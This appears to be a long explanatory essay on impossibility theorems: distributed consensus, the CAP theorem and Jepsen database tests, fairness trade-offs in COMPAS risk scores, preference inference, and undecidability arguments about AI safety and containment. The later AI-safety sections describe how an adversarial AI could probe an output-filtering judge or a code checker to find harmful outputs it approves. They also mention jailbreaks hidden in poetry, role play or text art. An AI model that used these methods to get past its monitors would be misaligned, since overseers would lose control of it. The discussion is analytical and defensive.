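Suppose several computers control the warehouse robots and must agree on whether to close an aisle. Each starts with a vote of 0 (keep it open) or 1 (close it), and they exchange messages until they decide. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no protocol can guarantee a decision under these conditions:

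- Every message arrives intact, but it may take any length of time.
- At most one computer crashes, and a crashed computer just stops.
- The computers have no synchronised clocks, so they can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one.
- Each computer is deterministic, meaning that its next step depends only on its current state and the messages it receives.

The theorem requires very little of the protocol. No two computers may decide differently, at least one must eventually decide, and both decisions must be possible, which excludes a protocol that always keeps the aisle open.

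The proof uses the idea that a computer that has the same information in two situations does the same thing in both. Lynch found this idea behind every proof in the survey. Fischer and colleagues assume that a suitable protocol exists, then show that it can run forever without reaching a decision. The state of the whole system is "open" if it could still lead to either decision.

The proof first shows that some set of starting votes leaves the decision open. Suppose instead that the starting votes always fixed the decision. We could then go from votes that lead to 0 to votes that lead to 1 by changing one vote at a time, for example from 000 to 001, 011 and 111. At some step, changing a single computer's vote would change the decision. But if that computer crashed before sending anything, the others would see no difference between the two cases and would decide the same way in both, which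 contradicts the assumption.

The harder step shows that the system can always deliver a waiting message and still be open, if it delays the message for long enough. Suppose that delivering message M to computer P always settled the decision, no matter when it happened. Then there would be some other message N such that delivering M straight away settles on one value, while delivering N first and then M settles on the other.

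If N goes to a different computer, the order can't matter, because each computer receives the same message either way. If N also goes to P, only P's state depends on which came first. If P stops responding, the others have to decide without it, because it may have crashed. But P may only be slow, and when it resumes, the order of its two messages could still lead to either value. The system would then have decided while either value was still possible, which is a contradiction.

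The system can repeat this step forever, delivering every message in turn without reaching a decision. This can happen even if no computer crashes, because the possibility of a crash means that the others can never safely wait for a silent computer.

### Two ways round the theorem

Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not show that such problems "cannot be 'solved' in practice". They suggested making more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring a decision only with probability 1, and other researchers did both.

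Michael Ben-Or published a randomised protocol in 1983, the year in which Fischer and colleagues first presented their theorem. Brooker, in *Distributed Consensus*, explains how it works. With five computers and at most one crash, each round goes as follows:

1. Each computer sends its current vote to all the others and waits until it has four votes.
2. If at least three of the four agree, it announces that value as the majority. Otherwise it announces that it is unsure.
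3. It waits for four announcements. If at least two of them name a majority, it decides on that value. If only one does, it adopts that value as its vote for the next round. If none does, it flips a coin to choose its next vote.

Two computers can never announce different majorities in the same round, because any two groups of three out of five overlap. If all five computers flip coins, the flips all match one time in 16, and the next round then produces a decision. Even if all five flipped coins in every round, the chance of 100 rounds without a match would be (15/16)^100, or about 0.16%. Brooker simulated the protocol 100,000 times and found that it needed surprisingly few rounds.

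An endless run is still possible, since the coins could keep failing to match, but its probability is zero. Ben-Or dropped the condition that computers are deterministic and accepted a slightly weaker goal in return.

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to make assumptions about timing. If every message arrives within a known time, a computer that hears nothing for that long can conclude that the sender has crashed. Gilbert and Lynch explain in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that a much weaker assumption is enough. The network can misbehave for any length of time, as long as it eventually delivers messages promptly for long enough and fewer than half the computers crash.

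Engineers design most practical consensus systems for these conditions. Such a system may stall until the network recovers, but it never lets two computers decide differently, however slow the network is. Stalling is usually better than disagreement, because a robot that waits a minute for an answer does less damage than two robots that receive contradictory answers.

Using the theorem well therefore means choosing which condition to drop, much as Dardashti recommends for physics. Brooker warns that people very often misread it as a proof that distributed consensus is impossible, when it concerns one specific problem in one specific model. But ignoring it would also be wrong. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* recommends remembering the endless run when a real system gets stuck and nobody knows why.

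### Databases during a network split

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed a related limit on services that keep their data on several servers. Gilbert and Lynch later proved a version of it, known as the CAP theorem after three properties:

- **Consistency:** the service answers as if there were a single, up-to-date copy of the data.
- **Availability:** every request to a working server eventually gets an answer.
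- **Partition tolerance:** the service keeps its other properties when the network splits into parts that cannot communicate.

The CAP theorem is that no service can stay consistent and answer every request if the links between its servers can fail. Suppose two servers record which aisles are closed, and the link between them fails. A supervisor closes aisle 3 through server A. A robot then asks server B whether aisle 3 is open. Server B has received the same information as it would have if nobody had closed the aisle. If it answers "open", the service is not consistent, and if it waits for the link to come back, the service may never answer.

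Gilbert and Lynch add that if messages can take any length of time, the same mistake can happen without a split. Server B can't tell a broken link from a slow one, so if it has to answer eventually, it may answer too early.

Engineers often summarised the CAP theorem as "pick two of three", and some used it to argue against traditional databases, which put consistency first. In 2012 Brewer warned that this slogan had always been misleading. The theorem only rules out having both perfect consistency and perfect availability while the network is split, and splits are rare. A service can have both the rest of the time, so designers have little reason to give up either permanently.

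Designers can also choose differently for each operation. During a split, a warehouse service could stop answering questions about closed aisles, because a wrong answer might cause a collision, but still show slightly outdated photographs of parcels. It could accept new orders on both sides, keep a log, and charge customers' cards once the link is back. Both properties are also matters of degree. A service that answers 99.99% of requests is not available in the theorem's sense, but most customers would be satisfied with it.

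### Testing what database makers promised

Many databases acknowledge writes, meaning they confirm to the user that they have saved the data. In 2013 the engineer Kyle Kingsbury tested whether several popular databases kept the writes they had acknowledged, in a project called Jepsen. Kingsbury's InfoQ article, *Jepsen*, describes the design. Each database ran on five machines while five client programs added different whole numbers to a set. In most tests, Kingsbury cut the network between the machines partway through and later reconnected them. Each client logged which writes the database acknowledged, and Kingsbury compared these logs with the numbers still in the database at the end.

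| Database and setting | Network split? | Acknowledged writes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Redis | Yes | 56% |
| MongoDB, no confirmation | Yes | 42% |
| MongoDB, main server confirms | Yes | 37% |
| MongoDB, two servers confirm | Yes | 34% |
| MongoDB, majority confirms | Yes | 2 writes out of 5,700 |
| Riak, latest write wins | No | 72% |
| Riak, latest write wins, with locks | Yes | 91% |
| Riak, both sides merged | Yes | None |

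In the Redis test, the main server was on the smaller side of the split and kept accepting writes. The larger side chose a new main server, which also accepted writes. When the network recovered, Redis demoted the old main server and discarded everything it had accepted since the split. MongoDB lost writes in a similar way, except at the majority setting, where a bug made it acknowledge writes that a majority had not confirmed.

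The CAP theorem did not require any of these losses. During a split, a database can refuse writes on the smaller side, which gives up availability, or accept them on both sides and merge them later, which gives up consistency. Riak took the second approach in the last test and kept every write. The percentages depend on how long the split lasts and what the clients are doing, so they are not estimates of losses in ordinary use.

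The creator of Redis, who writes as antirez, replied that Kingsbury was reasoning about formal correctness and not real production environments, where some kinds of split are much more likely than others. This is a fair defence of the design, since many users would rather have a fast cache than a perfect one, but they can make that choice only if they know about the trade-off. According to Jepsen, the Redis documentation warned by 2020 that there is "always a window for losing acknowledged writes". Lynch had hoped impossibility theorems would produce this kind of clarification.

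Aerospike's makers promoted it as a database with reliable transactions, but in 2015 Kingsbury found that it lost updates during network partitions. In the company's forum thread *Aerospike loses data during network partitions?*, a reply explained that the system favoured availability, so it would lose writes if both sides of a partition accepted them. Aerospike then built a mode with strong consistency and less availability, and in 2017 it asked Jepsen to test it.

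The database engineer Jim Starkey called the CAP theorem false. When Kingsbury tested NuoDB, the database Starkey had designed, it lost no acknowledged writes, but it stopped responding on both sides of a network split until the split ended, so it had given up availability. Starkey replied that a more useful definition of availability would require only one side to keep working. The theorem allows that, and other databases already did it. Starkey had chosen a different goal, which is a good response to an impossibility theorem if the maker says so, but he had not refuted the theorem.

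Makers still sometimes promise both consistency and availability. *NATS 2.12.1* (Kingsbury, 2025) reports tests of a messaging system whose documentation described it as both always available and linearizable, which means consistent in the CAP theorem's sense. At most one of these claims can be true. In the tests, a connected majority of NATS servers kept running while isolated servers stopped, as in most systems of its kind. Simple network splits caused no losses in this version.

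In one test with simulated power failures, the messaging system NATS lost 131,418 of 930,005 acknowledged messages, about 14%. By default, it acknowledged messages immediately but forced them to disk only every two minutes. The CAP theorem concerns communication between servers, so it does not cover this problem. A reader who checked only whether a system respects known impossibility theorems would have missed it.

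A well-built system can also have one feature that is claimed to do more than it can. In 2020 Jepsen found no problems with the basic reads and writes of the database etcd. But etcd also offered locks, which programs use to make sure that only one of them changes something at a time. The locks could not guarantee that on a network where delays have no upper limit. The etcd team began writing new documentation about which guarantees users could rely on.

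### The COMPAS dispute

Some courts in the United States use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined one such tool, COMPAS, using records from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of those who received it in each group reoffended.

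Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the pattern ProPublica found follows from the property that Northpointe defended, because reoffending rates differed between the groups. The proof is one line of algebra:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The terms apply to each group separately:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
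- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but were labelled low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but were labelled high risk.

The formula comes from counting people. The tool correctly labels a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group as high risk. For each of these people, it wrongly labels (1 − PPV)/PPV others as high risk. The false positive rate is the fraction of the group wrongly labeled high risk divided by 1 − p, the fraction who do not reoffend.

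Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is therefore about one and a half times as likely to get a high-risk label as someone in group B who will not reoffend. We could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.43 by wrongly labelling 260 people high-risk instead of 173. But then only half the people labelled high-risk in group B would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same label differently for each group.

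In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which further increases the difference in false positive rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that give a probability instead of a label. They considered three conditions:

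- In each group, a score means what it appears to mean, so 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can nearly hold only if one of these exceptions nearly holds.

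### Is fairness impossible?

These theorems show that particular statistical equalities conflict when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, not that fairness is impossible. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Someone who thinks that only one of the equalities matters, or that none captures fairness, can accept the theorems without concluding that every score is unfair. Kleinberg and colleagues' result applies to any method of assigning scores, including a panel of judges, so the theorems are not a reason to prefer human judgement to software.

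The size of the conflict also matters. If the base rates in the example were 0.41 and 0.40, the false positive rates would differ by only about one percentage point. With the original base rates of 0.5 and 0.4 but a PPV of 0.9, the false positive rates would be 0.07 and 0.05. Better predictions can therefore remove most of the difference even if the base rates stay unequal. A maker who could build a more accurate tool cannot use the theorem as an excuse for not doing so.

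The base rates also depend on a modelling claim, because courts usually measure reoffending by new arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, the recorded base rates will differ by more than the behaviour does. The algebra would still be correct, but equal PPVs would no longer show that people labelled high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in each group.

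Ignoring the theorems is also a mistake. A company that promises a risk score with equal PPVs and equal error rates for every group, whatever the base rates, makes the same kind of promise as a database maker who offers full consistency and constant availability. A law that required all these equalities exactly would leave courts with almost no usable scores.

A more honest company would state which equality its score satisfies and publish the differences in the other measures. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend an equality, and the best choice probably depends on how people labeled high-risk are treated. False positives do serious harm if the label leads to longer sentences, but false negatives may be worse if it leads to extra help with housing or treatment, because people who need the help don't get it.

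## Assessing claims that undecidability makes AI safety impossible

Several arguments that safe advanced AI is impossible start from theorems about what programs can compute or prove. These theorems are among the most secure in mathematics, but the steps that apply them to a real AI system are doubtful.

### Three theorems and their conditions

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no checker can do this correctly for every program and input when the programs have no limit on time or memory. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer, making the answer wrong. A question that no program can always answer correctly is called undecidable.

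Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, then no checker can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the code itself, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines.

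Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. If a system is consistent, includes enough whole-number arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list, then there is a statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove. A stronger system may settle that statement, but it will leave others open. Some weaker theories, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, do settle every statement in their language.

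### A program that is safe exactly when another never stops

The usual way to connect these theorems to safety is a program with two steps:

```
run program P
unlock the chemical store
```

The program unlocks the store if and only if P stops. Running P is harmless in itself because P has no access to the outside world, so the program is safe exactly when P never stops. A checker that could recognise every safe program would also solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

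The program P can be very short. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. In a simulation, it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without opening the safe, but checking finitely many numbers cannot show that it never will.

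Suppose a program opens a safe only if it finds a counterexample to a conjecture. A proof of the conjecture would show that the program never opens the safe. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed this for a program that searches for counterexamples to that theorem. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all such programs, but it does not show that any particular program's behavior will remain unknown.

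### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the two-step program to argue that total containment is impossible in principle. The paper's 2016 preprint divides containment into two tasks. The first is to decide whether a program R will harm people when its input is D, the state of the world. The second is to block R if it will and let it run otherwise. The two-step program shows that no procedure can do the first task for every R and D.

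Containing a superintelligence, however, means controlling one program rather than all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two cases by assuming that the superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input may include any program to simulate, and that it has at least one operation that harms people. Judging what it will do would then require judging every program it might run.

A machine that could run any program in isolation, but never acted on the results, would meet the first part of this assumption and be harmless. The argument works only if the result of an arbitrary program can trigger the harmful operation, and designers have some choice about whether it can.

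The definition of containment is also very demanding because the controller must allow every harmless run. A controller that keeps the machine switched off prevents all harm, and another might block every harmful run but also one harmless run by mistake. Neither counts as containing the machine. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect controller but does not show how good an imperfect one could be.

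Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the machine to programs that people can verify. They rejected this because they think a system that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such limits. This may be right, but it is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem. They also acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without a proof that no app will start a nuclear war, and that we cannot use computability theory to determine whether we could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence.

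To show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze, the preprint mentioned about 40 Turing machines (very simple model computers) with five internal states. Researchers believed that these machines never halt but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the question for every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof. No algorithm can decide whether every Turing machine halts, but people can still prove whether particular machines do, including some that had long seemed difficult.

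Alfonseca and colleagues also applied Rice's theorem to the property of harming humans. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the theorem covers only properties of a program's inputs and outputs, and that some traits people care about depend on how the program computes. For example, two programs may both send a car the command to brake, but one may send it too late. Fox concludes that deciding whether a machine is contained or moral is not necessarily impossible. This objection limits what Rice's theorem can show, but it doesn't affect the argument from the two-step program, which relies only on the halting problem.

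### Particular programs

The *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which holds that powerful AI systems cannot be contained, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

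Termination provers are good evidence for this reply. These tools try to prove that a particular program stops, a question Turing showed to be undecidable in general. In the 2000s, Microsoft researchers built one called Terminator for Windows device drivers, where an endless loop can freeze the computer. When someone defines a recursive function for use in a proof, Lean also tries to prove that the recursion ends, and the user must supply a proof if it fails. Such tools do not contradict Turing's theorem, because they can stop without an answer.

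A checker can safely give up on a program if it rejects that program by default. For example, the Linux kernel accepts certain small extension programs only if its verifier can prove them safe, and it rejects the rest, including some that would have done no harm.

CSER also argues that developers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs. This part of the reply is weaker now that AI agents routinely write and run code. But developers can still isolate that code, limit how long it runs and restrict what it can affect. CSER concedes that an AI system may be too complicated to predict in practice, even if no theorem rules out predicting it. For large neural networks, that is probably a more serious problem than undecidability.

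### Building safety into the architecture

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same theorems but reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. It represents human values by a judge, a program that takes an AI system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. No checker can decide, for every AI system, whether the judge would approve all of that system's outputs. But developers choose which systems to build, so the paper recommends starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

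Their main example is a filter in which a judge examines the AI system's output. If the judge approves, the user receives that output. If not, the user receives a default output that the judge is known to approve.

The proof is short because the filter releases only outputs that the judge has approved. It assumes only that the AI system always stops, so it applies even to a malicious one. All the safety therefore comes from the judge. If the judge wrongly approves one harmful output in 10,000, a system that produces harmful outputs by accident will rarely get one past it, but a system that can test outputs on the judge beforehand could search for the harmful ones it approves.

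Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They suggest that the closest thing in use is Constitutional Classifiers, trained models that block harmful outputs. A trained classifier can replace the judge in the filter, but the theorem then guarantees only that the classifier approved the output.

The system has to stop because the judge cannot examine an output that never arrives. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always stops, since it consists of a fixed number of arithmetic operations. An agent may run forever because it calls the network in a loop. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

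Loops cause another problem for a judge that checks one output at a time. It might approve an order to open a warehouse gate, and later approve an order to drive through the gateway at full speed. Either order could be harmless alone. To catch a harmful combination, the judge needs a record of what the agent has already done and information about what is on the other side of the gate.

Melo and colleagues also claim that if a system always halts, its alignment becomes decidable, but this also requires a limit on the length of inputs. A program could take a number n, run P for n steps, and give a harmful output only if P has stopped by then. It would halt on every input, but it would be safe on all of them exactly when P never stops. With a limit on length, a checker could try every input, as Melo and colleagues describe, although they admit this is impractical. For messages of 1,000 bits,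 or about 125 characters, the number of possible inputs has 302 digits. The filter avoids this problem because it judges only the outputs the system produces.

### From general intelligence to universal computation

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, April 2026) makes a much stronger claim. It reports "a mathematical proof of the inevitability of misalignment" and recommends that society stop trying to perfect each AI system and instead rely on many different systems to keep each other in check.

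The proof in the paper's supplement, *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, is about whether an agent's outputs eventually settle as the agent learns or adapts. For any program P, we can describe an agent that simulates P, varies its outputs while P runs, and gives a constant output once P stops. The outputs settle if and only if P stops, so no method can decide for every agent whether its outputs will settle.

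This much is correct, but the supplement then extends the result to "any LLM AI agent", which changes the order of the quantifiers. The proof shows that for every method there is an agent on which it fails, not that there is an agent on which every method fails, let alone that all agents are like this. An agent that replies "no" to everything is a counterexample to the extended claim, because its outputs have plainly settled.

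Even the correct part is not about alignment, because an agent's outputs may settle on something harmful or keep varying harmlessly. A system can also be aligned even if we cannot decide whether it is. For example, the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is very probably safe, although nobody can prove it.

The supplement also argues from Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently general system will encounter true statements its formal framework cannot prove, so it must fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, with unpredictable results. But a system can act safely without settling every statement. For example, a robot can stop when it cannot determine whether an aisle is clear.

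Both arguments apply to AI only if general intelligence requires universal computation, the ability to run any program. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, a 2025 preprint by the same team, asserts that any AGI "must be computationally universal", because systems limited to something like Presburger arithmetic are predictable but not expressive enough. The published paper treats this as a presumption.

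The presumption may well be true, but it wouldn't establish much. A laptop with enough memory can run any program, and so can a person with enough paper. If universality made a system impossible to control, nobody could control a laptop. The risk depends on which programs a system will run and what it can do with the results, and the proof covers neither.

### Does a diverse group of agents follow?

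The recommendation does not follow from the theorem. According to the supplement, the same proof shows that steering an AI system's behaviour is impossible. If so, steering a group of systems would be impossible too. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues reply, in effect, that a group allows "soft controllability" without guarantees. But imperfect control might also be enough for a single system.

They also argue separately for diversity on the grounds that the chance of all the agents becoming harmful falls exponentially with their number. If each of five agents had an independent 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all five would is one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one would is 41%, and it rises with every agent added. Diversity therefore helps if the good agents can stop a bad one in time, and makes things worse if one bad agent can do irreversible damage.

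The calculation also depends on the agents' risks being independent, which is a strong assumption for models with similar training data and methods. If there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes every agent harmful, adding agents cannot bring the overall risk below 5%, even if they have different goals.

The experiments do not fill this gap. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical topics and analysed 1,029 comments. In one set of debates, a human expert tried to provoke commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, tried to provoke other open models. The researchers used an index combining changes in meaning, tone and complexity to identify when a model's opinion had shifted. The commercial models rarely shifted, while the open models shifted often and produced a wider range of views.

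Both the models and the provocateurs differed between the two sets, so we can't tell which caused the difference in results. The debates also didn't test whether a varied group can stop a harmful agent. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret the open models' flexibility as a source of resilience, but a model that changes its position whenever it is provoked could equally be a liability.

King's College London's press release, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), said the result made "perfect guaranteed alignment impossible". This is closer to the mathematics than the paper's "inevitability of misalignment", because "guaranteed" makes it a claim about what people can prove. But the release also repeated the claim that the open models had created a more resilient ecosystem.

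Dolan (2026), in *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help*, reported that a balanced group of agents helps prevent one system from becoming dominant, but the experiments did not measure this. The article also quotes Hector Zenil, the paper's senior author, who said that the work "does not mean AI safety is hopeless" and called the results a proof of principle. The abstract suggests a stronger claim than the one Zenil defends.

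### Guardrails and self-modification

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem to argue that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. The paper's theorem is that no checker can verify every truth related to the forbidden prompts. In the proof, the truth that the checker cannot verify is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than n bits. If the checker could verify such a statement for large n, a program of n bits or fewer could search for a verified example and print the prompt, contradicting the statement.

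The unprovable truth concerns the prompt's complexity, whereas a guardrail has to recognise whether the prompt breaks the rules. For example, a policy might forbid every prompt containing the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it, so the theorem applies, but a simple text search catches them all. The theorem therefore cannot imply that some forbidden prompts get through.

Real policies are much harder to enforce because they depend on meaning. Vassilev describes attacks that hide a harmful request in poetry, role play or pictures made of text characters, and cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. These attacks are better evidence for the conclusion than the theorem. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep searching for new attacks and updating the rules, is sensible and doesn't depend on the theorem.

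*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that restricting AI to finite, halting machines, as Melo and colleagues suggest, does not solve the problem. Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) shows that no procedure can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures, so no method can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment, which is all the verification a company selling one system needs.

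The paper's more interesting claim is about systems that modify themselves. No algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita infers that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, which would mean the system is no longer general.

Here too, a guarantee that is impossible for systems in general can be easy to build into a particular one. Suppose a chatbot can rewrite everything except a small module that cuts each answer off at 1,000 characters. Its behaviour may keep changing indefinitely, but its answers will never exceed the limit. Gumbau Mezquita counts restrictions like this as a sacrifice of generality, and in that sense the module is one, but the chatbot could still be arbitrarily intelligent. It is much harder to find a module this simple for a property like "never harms anyone".

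### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle, in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, makes a more careful claim. A gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. It may take as long as it likes, but must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm all compliance? |
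|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Anyone who sees a program open the safe can confirm that it broke the rule, but a program that has kept the safe closed for a year might still open it tomorrow. With the other rules, even violations can be impossible to confirm, because an unanswered request may still be answered, and if only one of the two reports has appeared, the other may just be late.

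Some safe programs can be proved safe, so the "No" for compliance means that no rulebook covers every safe program. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that any given rulebook misses. The program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A rulebook that makes no mistakes can never certify this program, so the program never opens the safe and is therefore safe. The program is only slightly longer than the one that checks the rulebook's certificates.

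A time limit makes all three rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until time is up. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. Someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if it is "unsafe". The gatekeeper is therefore wrong about this program if its verdict comes early enough for the program to act on it before time is up.

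Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was ever right. For a program with m bits of memory and no time limit, the worst case takes on the order of 2^m steps, or about 10^30 for just 100 bits.

Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. A 128-step test missed none at any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical".

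The one exception was that the test, however long it ran, wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret. The rejected programs published the same endless report at two different speeds, so the two versions never matched when the test stopped. Random strings of instructions also don't resemble code that an AI system writes, and Pérez-Acle does not present the results as estimates for real agents.

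### Programs written against their checker

No universal checker exists, so every real one has to make mistakes, leave some programs unjudged, or take too long. Leaving programs unjudged is the best choice in most settings. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can do its job if there is a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must reject. It may admit or reject any other program.

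The drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects some useful programs, and the share it rejects can grow quickly as programs get larger. In one experiment, Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a very simple kind. A rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A cautious rule may therefore be fine for small kernel extensions but too restrictive for an agent meant to do a software engineer's job.

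Rule writers can sometimes make compliance easier to confirm by requiring a visible action. "Never misuse customer data" is hard to confirm from evidence, but "record each request in the log before changing any data" is confirmed as soon as the program does it. The second rule is useful only if the log helps someone catch misuse, and the claim that it does is a modelling claim.

Undecidability arguments are most relevant when a human attacker, or an AI system that writes code for review, wants to get something harmful past the checker. Results about random programs are not reassuring in that case, because the adversary can search for the rare program on which the checker fails. A capable adversary can exploit an ordinary gap in the checker and doesn't need the exotic constructions used in the proofs.

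The programs in these undecidability proofs work by running their own checker, so their author needs a copy of it or a way to consult it. An AI system that can submit thousands of versions and see each verdict can learn a checker's weaknesses without reading its code. Developers can make this harder by keeping the checker's details private, limiting resubmissions, and treating repeated near misses as a warning about the author.

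## Assessing impossibility results about human values

The undecidability arguments would still apply if everyone agreed on what an AI system should do. Other impossibility theorems are about how to learn what a system should do, from one person's behaviour or from many people's conflicting preferences. Their assumptions are closer to practice, because developers train AI systems on people's choices.

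### One choice, three explanations

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what someone wants by looking for a reward function that explains their behaviour. The robot in the off-switch game has to make a similar inference from its owner's orders.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that people's behaviour alone does not determine what they value, because people make mistakes. An explanation of someone's behaviour combines a reward function with a "planner" that turns the reward function into choices, including mistaken ones. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

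Suppose Alice always takes tea when she could have coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| How Alice chooses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks the best option | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| She picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| She takes tea whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | Tea |

An assistant that relied on the first explanation would bring Alice tea, and one that relied on the second would bring her coffee. Watching her in other situations would not show which explanation is right, because reversing both the rewards and the way she chooses leaves every predicted choice the same. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the assistant does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her choices.

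Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates an explanation, in any reasonable programming language. The second explanation is then about as simple as the first, since it differs only by two minus signs. Every realistic account of Alice can be reversed in this way. The third is close to the simplest possible, because every explanation has to generate her behaviour and this one does almost nothing else.

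A realistic account is probably longer, since it must also specify which choices are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an account of such errors contains information that the behaviour does not. They present this only as a conjecture, and the problem of the reversed twin does not depend on it.

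### What an assumption about mistakes restores

The theorem shows that observing people's behaviour and favouring simple explanations of it is not enough to learn what they want. But people work out what others want every day, so they must share some further assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. Asking someone what they want still requires such an assumption, because the answer is also behaviour. But few would dispute the assumption that people usually mean what they say.

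Evidence about how Alice reaches a decision could also help identify what she wants. Suppose she stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want to win and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his cards are better. Inspecting her reasoning could show which is true, but only if we knew what each part of it represented.

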